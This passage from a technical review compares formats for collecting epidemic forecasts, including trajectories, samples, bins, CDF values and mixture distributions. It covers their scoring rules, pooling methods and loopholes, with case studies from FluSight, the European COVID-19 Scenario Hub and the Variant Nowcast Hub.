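with the sum over all pairs of weeks. Organisers choose the weights w and the power p, usually 0.5 or 1. Lower is better for both scores. Ziel and Berk (2019), in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, note that the energy score is strictly proper, whereas the variogram score is only proper.

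The two-week example shows what each score can miss. Suppose each week truly has mean 100 and standard deviation 10, with a correlation of 0.8. Three forecasts then have these expected scores, with p = 0.5 and a weight of 1:

| Forecast | Energy score | Variogram score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.4 | 0.77 |
| Correct weeks, but independent | 8.7 | 1.82 |
| Correct correlation, but both means 10 too high | 12.2 | 0.77 |

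Ignoring the correlation makes the energy score only 3% worse but more than doubles the variogram score. Raising the forecasts for both weeks by the same amount doesn't change the variogram score, because the difference between them stays the same.

Researchers disagree about how much the energy score's small response matters. In one of Ziel and Berk's simulations, the true correlation was −0.8 and the forecast's was 0.3. The energy score got only 5% worse, compared with about 25% for the variogram score. Ziel and Berk argue that such percentages are misleading, since a small difference can still be statistically clear if the score varies little from one forecast to the next. The energy score did identify the correct model in their tests, but they used 512 forecasts, which would take a weekly hub almost ten years to collect for one place.

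Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts*, tested scores on 30 forecasts, including some of more than 100 variables. They set the size of each error so that the log score would detect it 80% of the time. When a forecast left out correlations between all the variables, the energy and variogram scores each detected this about a quarter of the time. The average CRPS detected it 8 or 9% of the time, barely more than the 5% allowed for false alarms. When the means of all the variables were wrong, the energy score detected it about 80% of the time and the variogram score 10%.

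*Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (2021) found that, on financial data, the energy score was generally the worst of four choices at distinguishing between models. The variogram score with p = 0.5 picked the wrong model least often. A hub that scores paths should report both, because the energy score catches errors in the forecast's level that the variogram score misses.

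But both scores need paths, and if a hub builds them itself, it scores teams on a dependence they never reported. When organisers know in advance which total or peak matters, they can ask for quantiles of that quantity directly and score them with the pinball loss, much as the early influenza competitions asked about the peak. But each new question then needs its own target, and a team's answers may contradict each other. Given the weekly forecasts in the two-week example, the chance of a total above 245 is at most 2.5% under any joint distribution, but the format would still let a team report 260 as its 0.975 quantile.

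## Collecting samples or trajectories instead

A team that simulates an epidemic 1,000 times can reduce the results to quantiles, or it can send some of the simulated values to the hub. Each value is a sample, or draw, from the team's predictive distribution. If the draws for successive weeks come from the same simulation, they form a trajectory. Trajectories let a hub answer questions about several weeks without assuming how the values in different weeks are related. The answers are also consistent with each other, because they all come from the same set of trajectories.

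### How a file marks a trajectory

Some teams draw each week's values separately, and a hub has to be able to tell such draws from trajectories. hubverse's *Sample output type*, part of the documentation for the shared data standards, explains that the identifier column shows which rows belong together. Suppose the example team sends two draws for each of two weeks:

| Week | Admissions | Identifier, if trajectories | Identifier, if separate draws |
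|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | s1 | s1 |
| 2 | 70 | s1 | s3 |
| 1 | 47 | s2 | s2 |
| 2 | 52 | s2 | s4 |

The forecast for each week is the same in both versions. With trajectories, the two-week totals are 160 and 99. With separate draws, the 90 could just as well go with the 52, so you can't work out the two-week totals from the file.

Organisers choose what each sample must link, such as all the weeks for one place. The software accepts files that link more, such as weeks and places together, and rejects files that link less. But it checks only the labels, so a team could draw each week separately, number the draws from 1 to 100 every time and still pass. CDC's *FluSight forecast hub* therefore asked teams in 2025–26 to describe how they had made their trajectories, and asked them not to submit draws taken solely from their quantile forecasts.

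### Scoring a limited number of draws

The simplest way to score m draws for one week is to treat them as a distribution that gives each draw a probability of 1/m. The CRPS is then

CRPS = (1/m) Σ |xᵢ − y| − (1/(2m²)) Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ|,

where the second sum covers all m² pairs of draws, including each draw paired with itself. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024), in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge*, chose this as the main score for a contest in which 13 teams forecast deaths in armed conflicts. Teams could send anywhere from 15 to 1,000 draws per forecast.

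This formula puts teams with few draws at a disadvantage. The m pairs that match a draw with itself have a distance of zero, so the second term understates the spread of the forecast. On average, this raises the score by E|X − X′|/(2m), where X and X′ are independent draws from the full distribution. If that distribution is right, the increase is 1/m of its expected CRPS (17.1 admissions in the running example). A team that sent 15 draws would expect a score 6.7% worse than its full distribution would get, compared with 1% for 100 draws and 0.1% for 1,000.

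The usual correction, called the fair CRPS, divides the second sum by 2m(m − 1) instead of 2m². With random draws, its expected value doesn't depend on how many a team sends. But it can reward teams whose draws aren't random. Suppose a team sends only 40 and 80, and the outcome is 60. The corrected score is 0. If the team had sent 180 instead of 80, the score would still be 0, because the extra distance from the outcome and the extra spread cancel out. With any number of draws, a team can raise its highest one without changing its score if the outcome is below that draw, and its score improves if the outcome is above it.

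The uncorrected score doesn't have this loophole. It equals the average doubled pinball loss of the sorted draws, treated as quantiles at levels 0.5/m, 1.5/m and so on. A team therefore does best by sending its quantiles at those levels instead of random draws. One entry in the conflict contest used evenly spaced quantiles to represent its distribution well. If every team must send 100 draws, the simplest choice is to leave the score uncorrected, since the disadvantage is only about 1%. The correction is more useful when the number of draws varies and organisers trust teams to draw at random.

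For trajectories, organisers also have to decide whether to score the weeks together. According to hubverse's *Transform sample model output into a forecast object*, the scoring software scores each week separately unless organisers specify what the samples link, in which case it uses multivariate scores. The energy score, one of these, has the same two terms as the CRPS, so a small number of draws affects it in the same way.

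### Errors in the tails and the cost of more draws

A 1% effect on the score may suggest that 100 draws are plenty, but they are too few to estimate the outer quantiles well. For the running example, nine out of ten estimates would fall within these ranges:

| Number of draws | 0.01 quantile (true value 17.1) | Median (true value 54.6) | 0.99 quantile (true value 174.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.2 to 23.6 | 49.2 to 60.5 | 126 to 210 |
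| 1,000 | 15.6 to 18.9 | 52.8 to 56.4 | 158 to 191 |
| 10,000 | 16.6 to 17.6 | 54.0 to 55.2 | 169 to 180 |

The table uses R's default formula, which puts the 0.99 quantile of 100 draws almost exactly at the second-highest draw, typically about 158. Some other formulas use the highest draw, typically about 187. A team can avoid most of this error by sending quantiles from its full set of simulations along with 100 trajectories.

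The ensemble's outer quantiles are also much steadier than any one team's because the ensemble pools more draws. If 20 teams send 100 draws each, about 20 of the 2,000 draws will lie above the pool's 0.99 quantile.

For rare events, draws can contain information that a list of quantiles leaves out. Hegre and colleagues describe a place with a 99% chance of no deaths and a 1% chance of 120. All 23 of the usual quantiles would be zero. The chance that at least one draw is 120 is 14% with 15 draws and 63% with 100, and it is almost certain with 1,000. This matters in conflict forecasting, where 87% of the monthly figures for countries are zero.

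Storage is a smaller problem. With 100 draws per forecast, a full submission to CDC's COVID-19 hub would have 26,500 rows, 4.3 times as many as with 23 quantiles. At about 140 bytes per row, the file would grow from about 0.85 to 3.7 megabytes. A year of weekly files from 40 teams would take up 7.7 gigabytes instead of 1.8. With 1,000 draws, a year of files would take up 77 gigabytes, which is still cheap to store but much less convenient to download and check every week.

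### Pooling the teams' draws

A hub can form a linear pool from draws by putting all the teams' draws together. It doesn't have to rebuild any distributions, and each trajectory stays whole. In hubEnsembles, the code that does this, *linear_pool_sample*, adds the team's name to each identifier so that one team's s1 doesn't get mixed up with another's. The package doesn't average same-numbered draws across teams, because the numbering is arbitrary. A hub that prefers a median ensemble can calculate quantiles from the draws first.

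If teams send different numbers of draws, pooling the draws gives more weight to the teams that send more. A team with 1,000 draws would count ten times as much as a team with 100. To give team i a weight of wᵢ, a hub should weight each of the team's mᵢ draws by wᵢ/mᵢ. If these two teams were weighted equally, each draw from the team with 100 would get a weight of 1/200, and each draw from the team with 1,000 would get 1/2,000.

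hubEnsembles doesn't do this. In the version of June 2025, the code stops with an error if teams supply different numbers of draws or if their weights differ, and Shandross and colleagues confirmed in January 2026 that the package supports only equal weights for samples. Organisers who use it therefore need to fix the number of draws or shorten some files by removing whole trajectories at random. The package can also produce a smaller ensemble that represents the teams almost equally. To select 100 trajectories from 30 teams, for example, it takes three from each team and one more from each of ten teams chosen at random.

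### What the European trajectories showed

The European COVID-19 Scenario Hub switched from collecting quantiles to collecting trajectories in mid-2022. *Characterising information gains and losses when collecting multiple epidemic model outputs* (Sherratt, Srivastava and colleagues, 2024) used that summer's projections to study what the hub had gained from the switch. The projections covered four scenarios, which combined an autumn booster campaign for either over-60s or all adults with optimistic or pessimistic assumptions about vaccine effectiveness.

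Five teams projected weekly cases and deaths in Belgium and the Netherlands for 52 weeks, and cases in Spain for 41 weeks. Three models covered each of these five targets. Four of the five models supplied 100 trajectories per target and scenario, and the fifth supplied 96, for a total of 5,920. The researchers pooled the trajectories without adjusting for the difference, so the fifth model had 32.4% of the weight instead of a third.

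Sherratt and her co-authors used the trajectories to answer questions that they couldn't have answered from the weekly quantiles. They added up the weekly values in each trajectory and found that 10% of all the trajectories exceeded the previous year's total. They also counted the peaks in each trajectory, using a five-week moving window to ignore small fluctuations, and estimated when the peaks would come and how high they would be. With trajectories, organisers can choose the period, the threshold or the definition of a peak after the teams have submitted.

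The study also compared three ensembles. The first pooled all the trajectories directly. For the other two, the researchers reduced each model's trajectories to 23 quantiles per week, then combined these either with a linear pool or by taking the median at each quantile level. All three ensembles had similar medians, but the two pools had much wider tails than the median ensemble. In Spain, the upper end of the 98% interval averaged 1,016 weekly cases per 100,000 people for the pooled trajectories and 173 for the median ensemble.

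This nearly sixfold difference arose because the median discarded information about very high incidence that the weekly quantiles contained. The linear pool also used only quantiles, and its results were almost identical to those from the trajectories. If one of three models predicts a far larger wave than the other two, its upper quantiles never reach the median ensemble. In a pool, that model has a third of the probability, so the pool's 0.99 quantile will be close to the model's 0.97 quantile. A hub can therefore keep such warnings by combining its quantile forecasts differently, without having to collect trajectories.

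The figure of 1,016 is uncertain because only about three of the 296 trajectories in each scenario for Spain lay above the 0.99 quantile in any week. Sherratt and colleagues didn't test how many trajectories would be enough, and they note that quantiles might be more stable when each model supplies only a few trajectories. Spain didn't have sustained high incidence that winter, but one winter isn't enough to tell whether a 98% interval was too wide.

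Trajectories also let a hub reuse old projections as new data arrive. The researchers compared each trajectory with the cases or deaths reported so far and gave it a weight inversely proportional to its average error, whichever team or scenario it came from. A trajectory that had missed by an average of 20 cases a week got twice the weight of one that had missed by 40. They updated the weights every week, starting after four weeks of data.

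The gains in accuracy were small. Compared with the unweighted ensemble, the weighted ones had a median relative WIS of 0.99 on the log scale. With all 31 weeks of data it was 0.77, but this seems to have left no later weeks for testing the weights. More data didn't always help. For deaths in Belgium, weights based on 14 to 26 weeks of data made the ensemble less accurate than the unweighted one. Still, the method requires no new simulations, so it could be useful when models take a long time to run.

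### The Variant Nowcast Hub

The US SARS-CoV-2 Variant Nowcast Hub, which opened in October 2024, collects samples of the share of infections caused by each of up to ten groups of variants. Teams submit these for the 50 states, Washington DC and Puerto Rico, and for each day from 31 days before the submission date to 10 days after it. The hub collects samples because the shares must add up to 100%, and their quantiles generally don't. For example, if two variants each have a 0.9 quantile of 60%, those two quantiles add up to 120%.

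According to *Collaborative estimation and evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 variant nowcasting in the United States* (MacArthur, Robacker and colleagues, 2026), a probabilistic submission to the hub consists of 100 samples. Each sample has a complete set of variant shares for every day and place the team covers, and automatic checks make sure each set adds up to one. Teams may link the days and places within a sample but don't have to. A full submission has about 2.2 million numbers, and the organisers limited the list to roughly ten groups of variants partly to leave room for enough samples.

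Scoring is complicated because nobody observes the true shares. Laboratories sequence only some specimens, and teams don't know in advance how many. If a state ends up with three sequences for a day, the observed share of a variant can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, however good the forecast was. The hub therefore waits 90 days and counts the sequences for each day and place. For each of a team's 100 samples, it then simulates 100 sets of that many sequences, assigning each sequence to a variant at random according to that sample's shares. It compares the resulting 10,000 sets of counts with the real counts using the energy score.

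The hub leaves out any day for which some sequences were already public when teams submitted, because teams could have improved their scores by copying the early figures. This rule excluded 9.8% of the days. The hub also scores each day and place separately, so the score depends on how well a forecast captures the way variants' shares vary together, but not on how well it captures the relationships between days or between places.

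In the first season, which ended in June 2025, only two of the five teams' models included samples. The other three provided single best estimates. The hub's baseline was hard to beat, although it pooled sequences from the whole country and gave every state the same forecast. Outside California, the better of the two models with samples had an energy score of 0.99 relative to the baseline, where values below 1 are better than the baseline. In California the two models scored 1.01 and 1.26. Both clearly beat the baseline in Colorado, with 0.79 and 0.89, but did worse in New York.

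MacArthur and colleagues think the baseline did well because there was so little local data. California had 9,220 sequences over the season, while Idaho, Maine and Nebraska had one each. A companion study, *Comparison of probabilistic nowcasts and forecasts of SARS-CoV-2 variant proportions* (MacArthur, Robacker and colleagues, 2026), supports this explanation. It used data from August 2022 to August 2024 to test 12 models that share information between states. These models beat a baseline on the energy score, with the largest advantage in places with more data. The United States averaged about 2,900 sequences a day in 2022 and about 265 in 2024. Neither study compared samples with another probabilistic format, so they show that a hub can run on samples but not that samples lead to better forecasts.

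### Which models and hubs can use them

Quantile regression can't produce trajectories, and neither can simulation models that draw each week separately. A hub that required trajectories would exclude teams with these models or push them to link weeks in ways their models don't.

This may be why the main US hubs have made trajectories optional. FluSight's 2025–26 rules called them a pilot and asked for exactly 100 per forecast, covering the current week and the next three. The other arrangements vary:

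| Project | Are samples required? | Number per forecast |
|---|---|---|
| FluSight, 2025–26 | No, optional in addition to quantiles | Exactly 100 |
| US COVID-19 hub, spring 2026 | No, optional in addition to quantiles | Set by the hub |
| Variant Nowcast Hub, 2026 | Only for probabilistic forecasts | 100 |
| VIEWS conflict challenge, 2023/24 | No, teams could send a single best estimate | 15 to 1,000 |
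| European COVID-19 Scenario Hub, from mid-2022 | Yes, in place of quantiles | Up to 100 |

The two projects that accepted a single best estimate treated it differently. The conflict challenge turned it into draws from a Poisson distribution with that mean, though its organisers admitted this would probably understate the uncertainty. The Variant Nowcast Hub scores best estimates separately and leaves those teams out of the energy score comparison. The hub's approach seems fairer because it doesn't judge teams on distributions they never submitted.

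## Collecting bins, formulas or mixtures instead

Before FluSight switched to quantiles, its teams gave a probability to each of a fixed set of ranges, or bins. In the last seasons with this format, they forecast the share of outpatient visits due to influenza-like illness. *Fast and accurate influenza forecasting in the United States with Inferno* describes 131 bins for this share, of which 130 were each a tenth of a percentage point wide and covered 0 to 13%, and the last covered 13% to 100%. For forecasts of when the season would start and peak, each week was a bin.

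### Scoring and pooling bins

Because bins hold probabilities, a hub can calculate log scores and linear pools without assuming a curve. The FluSight organisers built their 2015–16 ensemble by averaging the teams' probabilities for each bin, according to *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016*.

A hub can also use past log scores to train the pool's weights. Diebold, Shin and Zhang (2022), in *On the Aggregation of Probability Assessments*, did this for inflation forecasts from the European Central Bank's quarterly survey of professional forecasters, which uses bins. They chose weights w that minimise

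−Σ log(Σ w(k) p(k, t)),

where p(k, t) is the probability that forecaster k gave to the bin containing the outcome in quarter t. The outer sum runs over up to 20 past quarters and the inner one over forecasters. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. Over 75 quarters from 2001 to 2019, the average log scores were:

| | Log score |
|---|---|
| Median forecaster | 2.17 |
| Best forecaster in hindsight | 2.02 |
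| Equal weights | 1.98 |
| Equal weights on the best group of up to four so far | 1.90 |
| Trained weights | 1.88 |

On a geometric average, the trained pool gave the outcome about 10% more probability than the equally weighted pool did. Part of the gain may have come from an artificial forecaster that Diebold and his co-authors added to the survey's 18. It spread its probability evenly over all the bins, so giving it some weight made the pool less confident.

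### Unknown ranges and arbitrary edges

Even for inflation in a stable economy, the survey's organisers had to keep changing the bins. They started with nine, raised the number to 14 during the financial crisis and later cut it to 12. They also later split the highest bin, which had covered everything above 3.5%, at 4%. To compare the whole period, Diebold and colleagues had to merge bins at the ends until the same 11 fitted every survey, which lost some detail about extreme outcomes.

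The width of the bins also affects the log score. *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions* reports that FluSight's bins were half a percentage point wide in 2015–16 and a tenth of a point wide the next season. If a forecast spreads its probability evenly within a wide bin, each of the five narrower bins covering the same range gets a fifth of that probability. The log score for a single bin is then worse by log 5, or 1.6, although the forecast is the same.

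Bins of equal width also make forecasts of severe seasons score worse. If a forecast centred on 6% of visits is three times as spread out as one centred on 2%, each bin near its centre has about a third as much probability, which adds about 1.1 to the log score. *Accurate influenza forecasts using type-specific incidence data for small geographic units* rescaled some of its bins to correct for this.

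Making the bins wider for larger values reduces that problem but makes the edges matter more. In the conflict forecasting contest, Hegre and colleagues sorted each team's draws into 11 bins to calculate a secondary log score. One bin covered 51 to 100 deaths and the next covered 101 to 250. Suppose team A is sure that there will be 90 to 100 deaths, team B is sure that there will be 200 to 250, and the outcome is 101. Team A missed by one death and gets the worst possible score, 9.98. Team B missed by at least 99 and gets the best, 0.014. (These scores use logarithms to base 2.)

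The scores stay finite because the organisers scaled every forecast to 1,000 draws and then added one artificial draw to each bin. The artificial draws make the score improper because they slightly flatten every forecast. A team that believes a bin has a probability of 50% would do best to put 50.45% of its draws there. The organisers say that binning makes the score improper, but the log score is proper for the probabilities of fixed bins.

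The ranked probability score is less sensitive to edges. It adds up the squared gaps between the forecast's cumulative probabilities and the outcome's, which are 0 below the outcome's bin and 1 from that bin upwards. Team A would score 1, because its forecast is wrong at only one edge. A forecast in a bin further away would score worse. The score works like the CRPS and is proper, so teams have no incentive to misreport.

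### Why FluSight's log scores were improper

FluSight treated the log score as a reward, so its limit of −10 corresponds to a maximum penalty of 10. A limit c gives teams a reason to report zero for unlikely bins. Suppose a team believes a bin has probability p, but reports zero and shares p among the other bins in proportion to their probabilities. Its expected penalty changes by

p(c + log p) + (1 − p) log(1 − p) ≈ p(c + log p − 1).

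This is negative if p is below e^(1 − c), which is about 1 in 8,100 for a limit of 10. Even if a team did this for nearly all 131 bins, it could expect to gain at most about 0.006 per forecast, so the harm was small.

A lower limit would distort forecasts more. When an outcome fell in a bin to which a forecaster had given zero probability, Diebold and colleagues replaced the zero with 1%. The forecasters had already answered the survey, so this didn't affect their answers. As a contest rule, however, it would set a limit of 4.6, and teams would do best to report zero for any bin they considered less than about 2.7% likely.

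The early rules may also have let teams gain by inflating their probabilities. Under the rules described in *Dynamic Bayesian Influenza Forecasting in the United States with Hierarchical Discrepancy* (2017), a forecast scored −10 if its probabilities added up to more than 1.1. Unless organisers rescaled the probabilities before scoring them, a team could raise every probability by 10% and improve each score by 0.095.

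The multibin score, which also counted probability in neighbouring bins, had a much larger effect. For the weekly percentages, FluSight counted five bins on either side of the outcome, and for the timing of the peak it counted one week on either side. Bracher (2019), in *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score*, shows that this is the same as blurring the forecast and then applying the ordinary log score. If the rule counts d bins on each side, blurring replaces each probability with the average of itself and its d neighbours on either side, and

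multibin penalty = log score of the blurred forecast − log(2d + 1).

Since the ordinary log score is proper, a team does best if its forecast matches its beliefs after the blurring. It should therefore submit something sharper than it believes. In one of Bracher's examples, a team thinks that the season will most likely peak in week 2:

| Peak week | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the team believes | 60% | 20% | 12.5% | 5% | 2.5% |
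| Its best report | 0% | 91% | 0% | 9% | 0% |

The best report assigns zero probability to the week the team considers most likely. Putting 91% on week 3 earns the same credit whether the peak comes in week 2 or week 3, and more if it comes in week 4. The expected penalty falls from 0.42 to 0.26.

Bracher then applied the method to real national forecasts from 2016–17 by a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory that had done very well for several years. Sharpening the forecasts would have improved the team's average score on all seven targets, by 0.03 to 0.11. The altered forecasts of next week's percentage had spikes with gaps between them, which would have made them useless to a health department. Bracher strongly doubts that anyone gamed the score on purpose. But teams often tune their models automatically to the contest's score, and that could produce the same distortion without anyone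 noticing.

The multibin score had one practical advantage, since later corrections to the data hardly affected it. But the organisers didn't need an improper score to get this advantage, because the ranked probability score also gives credit for near misses. From 2019–20, FluSight counted only the bin that contained the outcome.

### CDF values at fixed points

A hub can instead ask for cumulative probabilities (CDF values), such as the chance of at most 100 admissions and the chance of at most 110. In the running example, these are 88.7% and 91.9%, so the bin for more than 100 and up to 110 admissions has a probability of 3.2%. *Model output* from hubverse gives the fact that software can do this subtraction as a reason for not having a separate format for bins.

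A CDF value gives the probability that the outcome will be at or below a threshold, and a hub can average these values across forecasts to form a linear pool. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* calculated the probabilities that experts and models gave to at least 2, 6, 10 and 20 cases, and scored each with the Brier score. This score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the threshold was reached and 0 if not. The CRPS is the integral of the Brier score over all thresholds, so Brier scores at four thresholds are a rough version of it that concentrates on the case counts officials care about.

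Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts on many subjects, normally asks for 201 CDF values for a question about a continuous quantity. Each value must be between 0.00005 and 0.2 higher than the last. If outcomes can fall outside the range, a forecast must put at least 0.1% probability beyond the open end. With a log score for the intervals, these rules would limit the penalty within the range to 9.9, almost the same as FluSight's limit. But the rules apply to the forecast instead of the score, so people whose beliefs already satisfy them have no reason to misreport.

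CDF values have the same range problem as bins. A website that writes its questions one at a time can manage this, but a hub collecting forecasts for 53 places and five weeks might need 265 ranges. A full submission would also have 53,265 rows, nearly nine times as many as with 23 quantiles.

The extra rows don't always add information. The Metaculus instructions suggest choosing a few percentiles, such as the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th, joining them with straight lines and adding a small uniform component. A forecast made this way contains only five quantiles and an assumed curve.

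### One formula per forecast

The most compact format is the name of a standard distribution and its parameters. "Lognormal, 4, 0.5" describes the whole running example, including the tail. From this, a hub can calculate the log score, the CRPS, any quantile and the chance of exceeding any threshold. Wadsworth and colleagues add optional entries for a lower and an upper limit.

The drawback is that many forecasts don't have a standard shape. A team that isn't sure whether a new variant has arrived may need a distribution with two peaks, and simulations or Bayesian models often produce distributions that no simple formula describes.

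Forcing such forecasts into a formula can change them considerably. In *Combining forecasts*, Funk describes a method for UK COVID-19 forecasts in which teams supplied six percentiles, from the 1st to the 99th. The organisers fitted a normal distribution to each team's list and pooled the results with equal weights. Fitting a normal distribution to the running example by least squares on the percentiles would raise the median from 54.6 to 75.9 admissions and lower the 0.99 quantile from 174.7 to 151.5. It would also give a 1% chance of negative admissions. Funk notes that a more flexible curve could replace the normal one.

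### Mixtures of standard distributions

Wadsworth and his co-authors propose that hubs collect weighted mixtures of standard distributions:

p(x) = Σ w(c) p(c, x),

where p(c, x) is the density of component c and the weights w(c) are positive and add up to 1. With enough normal components, a mixture can approximate any continuous distribution as closely as one likes. Suppose the example team thinks there is a 10% chance that a new variant has arrived. It could send two rows:

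| Family | Parameter 1 | Parameter 2 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Lognormal | 5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The variant raises the chance of more than 200 admissions from 0.5% to 2.0%. If the outcome is 200, the log score is 7.5 instead of 8.9.

In the proposed file, each row also has four columns for the place, the target, the type of forecast and the time unit. Seventeen components would therefore fill 136 cells, compared with 138 for 23 quantiles in a six-column file. This comparison slightly favors the mixture because it counts the identifying columns in every row. Without those columns, 17 components take 68 entries and 23 quantiles take 46, and 46 entries would hold 11 components. Eleven components are still plenty, and with five per forecast, a full submission to CDC's COVID-19 hub would have only 1,325 rows.

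Pooling is simple because a mixture of mixtures is another mixture. The hub puts all the teams' rows in one table and multiplies each row's weight by its team's weight. This gives the linear pool exactly, without rebuilding any distributions.

Wadsworth and colleagues illustrate the method with two forecasts and an outcome of 3. The first forecast has the better log score, 1.55 against 1.85, and the second has the better CRPS, 0.53 against 0.63. They then weight each forecast in proportion to the density it gave to the outcome. The densities are 0.213 and 0.157, so the first weight should be

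0.213 / (0.213 + 0.157) = 0.575.

But the published code uses the CDFs at 3 instead of the densities and gets 0.529. The correct weights improve the pool's log score only from 1.678 to 1.665. The mistake could matter far more in other cases, because the CDF is highest for a forecast that lies entirely below the outcome, even if it missed badly.

Even with the right densities, the method isn't a good way to weight teams over a season. If the same difference in log score continued for 20 weeks, multiplying the densities would give the first team a weight of 99.8%. Diebold and colleagues object to this kind of weighting because it assumes that one of the models is true, so with enough data it puts nearly all the weight on one model. They instead chose weights that give the pool itself a good log score, which avoids that assumption.

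### How well mixtures fit old forecasts

Wadsworth and his co-authors tested whether mixtures could stand in for forecasts that hubs had already collected. They sampled national influenza forecasts from 26 teams and fitted five mixtures to each, with one to five normal components that shared a standard deviation. The fitting algorithm converged for all five mixtures on 1,103 of the 1,141 forecasts.

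They did the same with national forecasts of COVID-19 deaths, and 2,319 of the 2,676 they had selected remained in the analysis. For these quantile forecasts, they minimised the sum of squared gaps between each level and the fitted CDF,

Σ (τ − F(q(τ)))².

The fits improved as they added components:

| Normal components | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza: correlation between original and fitted probability of the outcome's bin | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
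| COVID-19: largest sum of squared gaps | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| COVID-19: correlation between original and fitted WIS | 0.9997 | 0.9995 | 0.9996 | 0.9996 | 0.9998 |

The influenza results are encouraging, but five components were often too few. A correlation of 0.89 means the fitted probabilities accounted for about 80% of the variation in the original ones. Adding components also didn't always raise the correlation. For four-week-ahead forecasts from one week in April 2015, it rose to 0.83 with three components but fell to 0.72 with five.

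For the COVID-19 forecasts, the WIS hardly distinguishes between good and bad fits. With one component, the worst fit had a root-mean-square error of about 15 percentage points across the 23 levels, assuming that forecast included all 23, yet the correlation was already 0.9997. Forecasts far from the observed value can dominate such a correlation, and their WIS mostly measures that distance, whatever their shape.

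The COVID-19 test also can't show whether the tails are right, since neither the original quantiles nor the WIS depends on the shape beyond the last quantile. Even at the last quantile, the fitting method penalizes errors only slightly. If the fitted curve puts a team's 0.99 quantile at level 0.98, it doubles the chance of a week above that value from 1% to 2% but adds only 0.0001 to the sum. Close agreement on the WIS is good evidence that a hub could switch formats without disturbing its rankings, but it isn't evidence that the new forecasts of extreme weeks would be reliable.

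### What mixtures would change for a hub

The strongest argument for mixtures is that each team would state its own tail. The hub could then calculate a log score from the density a team submitted, instead of from one the hub had made up. This works well for teams whose models already produce a formula. A team with 10,000 simulations has some evidence about the tail, but still has to choose components to describe it. A team that uses quantile regression has to invent the tail. Its guess may be better than the organisers' would be, but a precise formula would hide that it was a guess.

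The choice of components matters because any mixture of normal distributions eventually has a thin tail. Wadsworth and colleagues' software also accepts lognormal, Student-t, Cauchy and other components, so teams wouldn't have to use normal ones.

When outcomes are whole numbers, teams could also exploit the log score by adding a narrow spike at one of them, as they could with rebuilt densities. If the example team gave 1% of its probability to a normal component with mean 55 and standard deviation 0.00001, its expected score would improve by about 0.14. As with rebuilt densities, the hub can prevent this by scoring probability instead of density, which for an outcome of 55 means the probability between 54.5 and 55.5.

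Separate mixtures for each week still leave out how the weeks are related. Suppose the team sends the two rows above for each of two weeks. If the variant is either present in both weeks or absent from both, and the weeks are otherwise independent, the chance that admissions exceed 200 in both weeks is about 1 in 390. Software that treats the weeks as fully independent would calculate a chance of about 1 in 2,400. A joint mixture could solve this by giving each scenario a single weight for all the weeks. Wadsworth and his co-authors leave that to future research.

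Wadsworth first set out the proposal in a 2022 thesis, *Mixture distributions in collaborative probabilistic forecasting of disease outbreaks*, but no hub appears to have adopted it. The hubverse standards have no format for formulas or mixtures, and hubverse's *Package 'hubEnsembles'* doesn't list them among the formats it can pool. A hub collecting mixtures would therefore have to write its own software to check, score and combine them.

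The closest precedent is an older format on Metaculus. According to its instructions for software developers (Metaculus, 2023), the site accepted the parameters of a logistic or normal curve, or of several superimposed curves. It now asks for CDF values instead. Metaculus doesn't give a reason for the change in its instructions, so the change isn't evidence that mixtures failed. CDF values do let people submit any shape without fitting components to it.

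### The formats compared

All the formats below allow a hub to calculate the CRPS or an approximation to it. The row counts are for one place and one week, with typical settings:

| Format | Rows | Log score | Linear pool | Information about the tails | Links between weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bins | 131 | Yes, for the bins | Average the probabilities | Total probability in each end bin | No |
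| CDF values | 201 | Yes, for the intervals between points | Average the probabilities | Total probability beyond each end | No |
| Quantiles | 23 | Only with an assumed curve | Only with assumed curves | Where the last 1% begins on each side | No |
| Separate samples | 100 | Only after binning or smoothing | Combine the draws | A few extreme draws | No |
| Trajectories | 100 | Only after binning or smoothing | Combine the trajectories | A few extreme draws | Yes |
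| Single formula | 1 | Yes | Average the densities | Complete, but limited to standard shapes | No |
| Mixture | 1 per component | Yes | Combine the rows | Complete, but sometimes invented | Only with a joint mixture |
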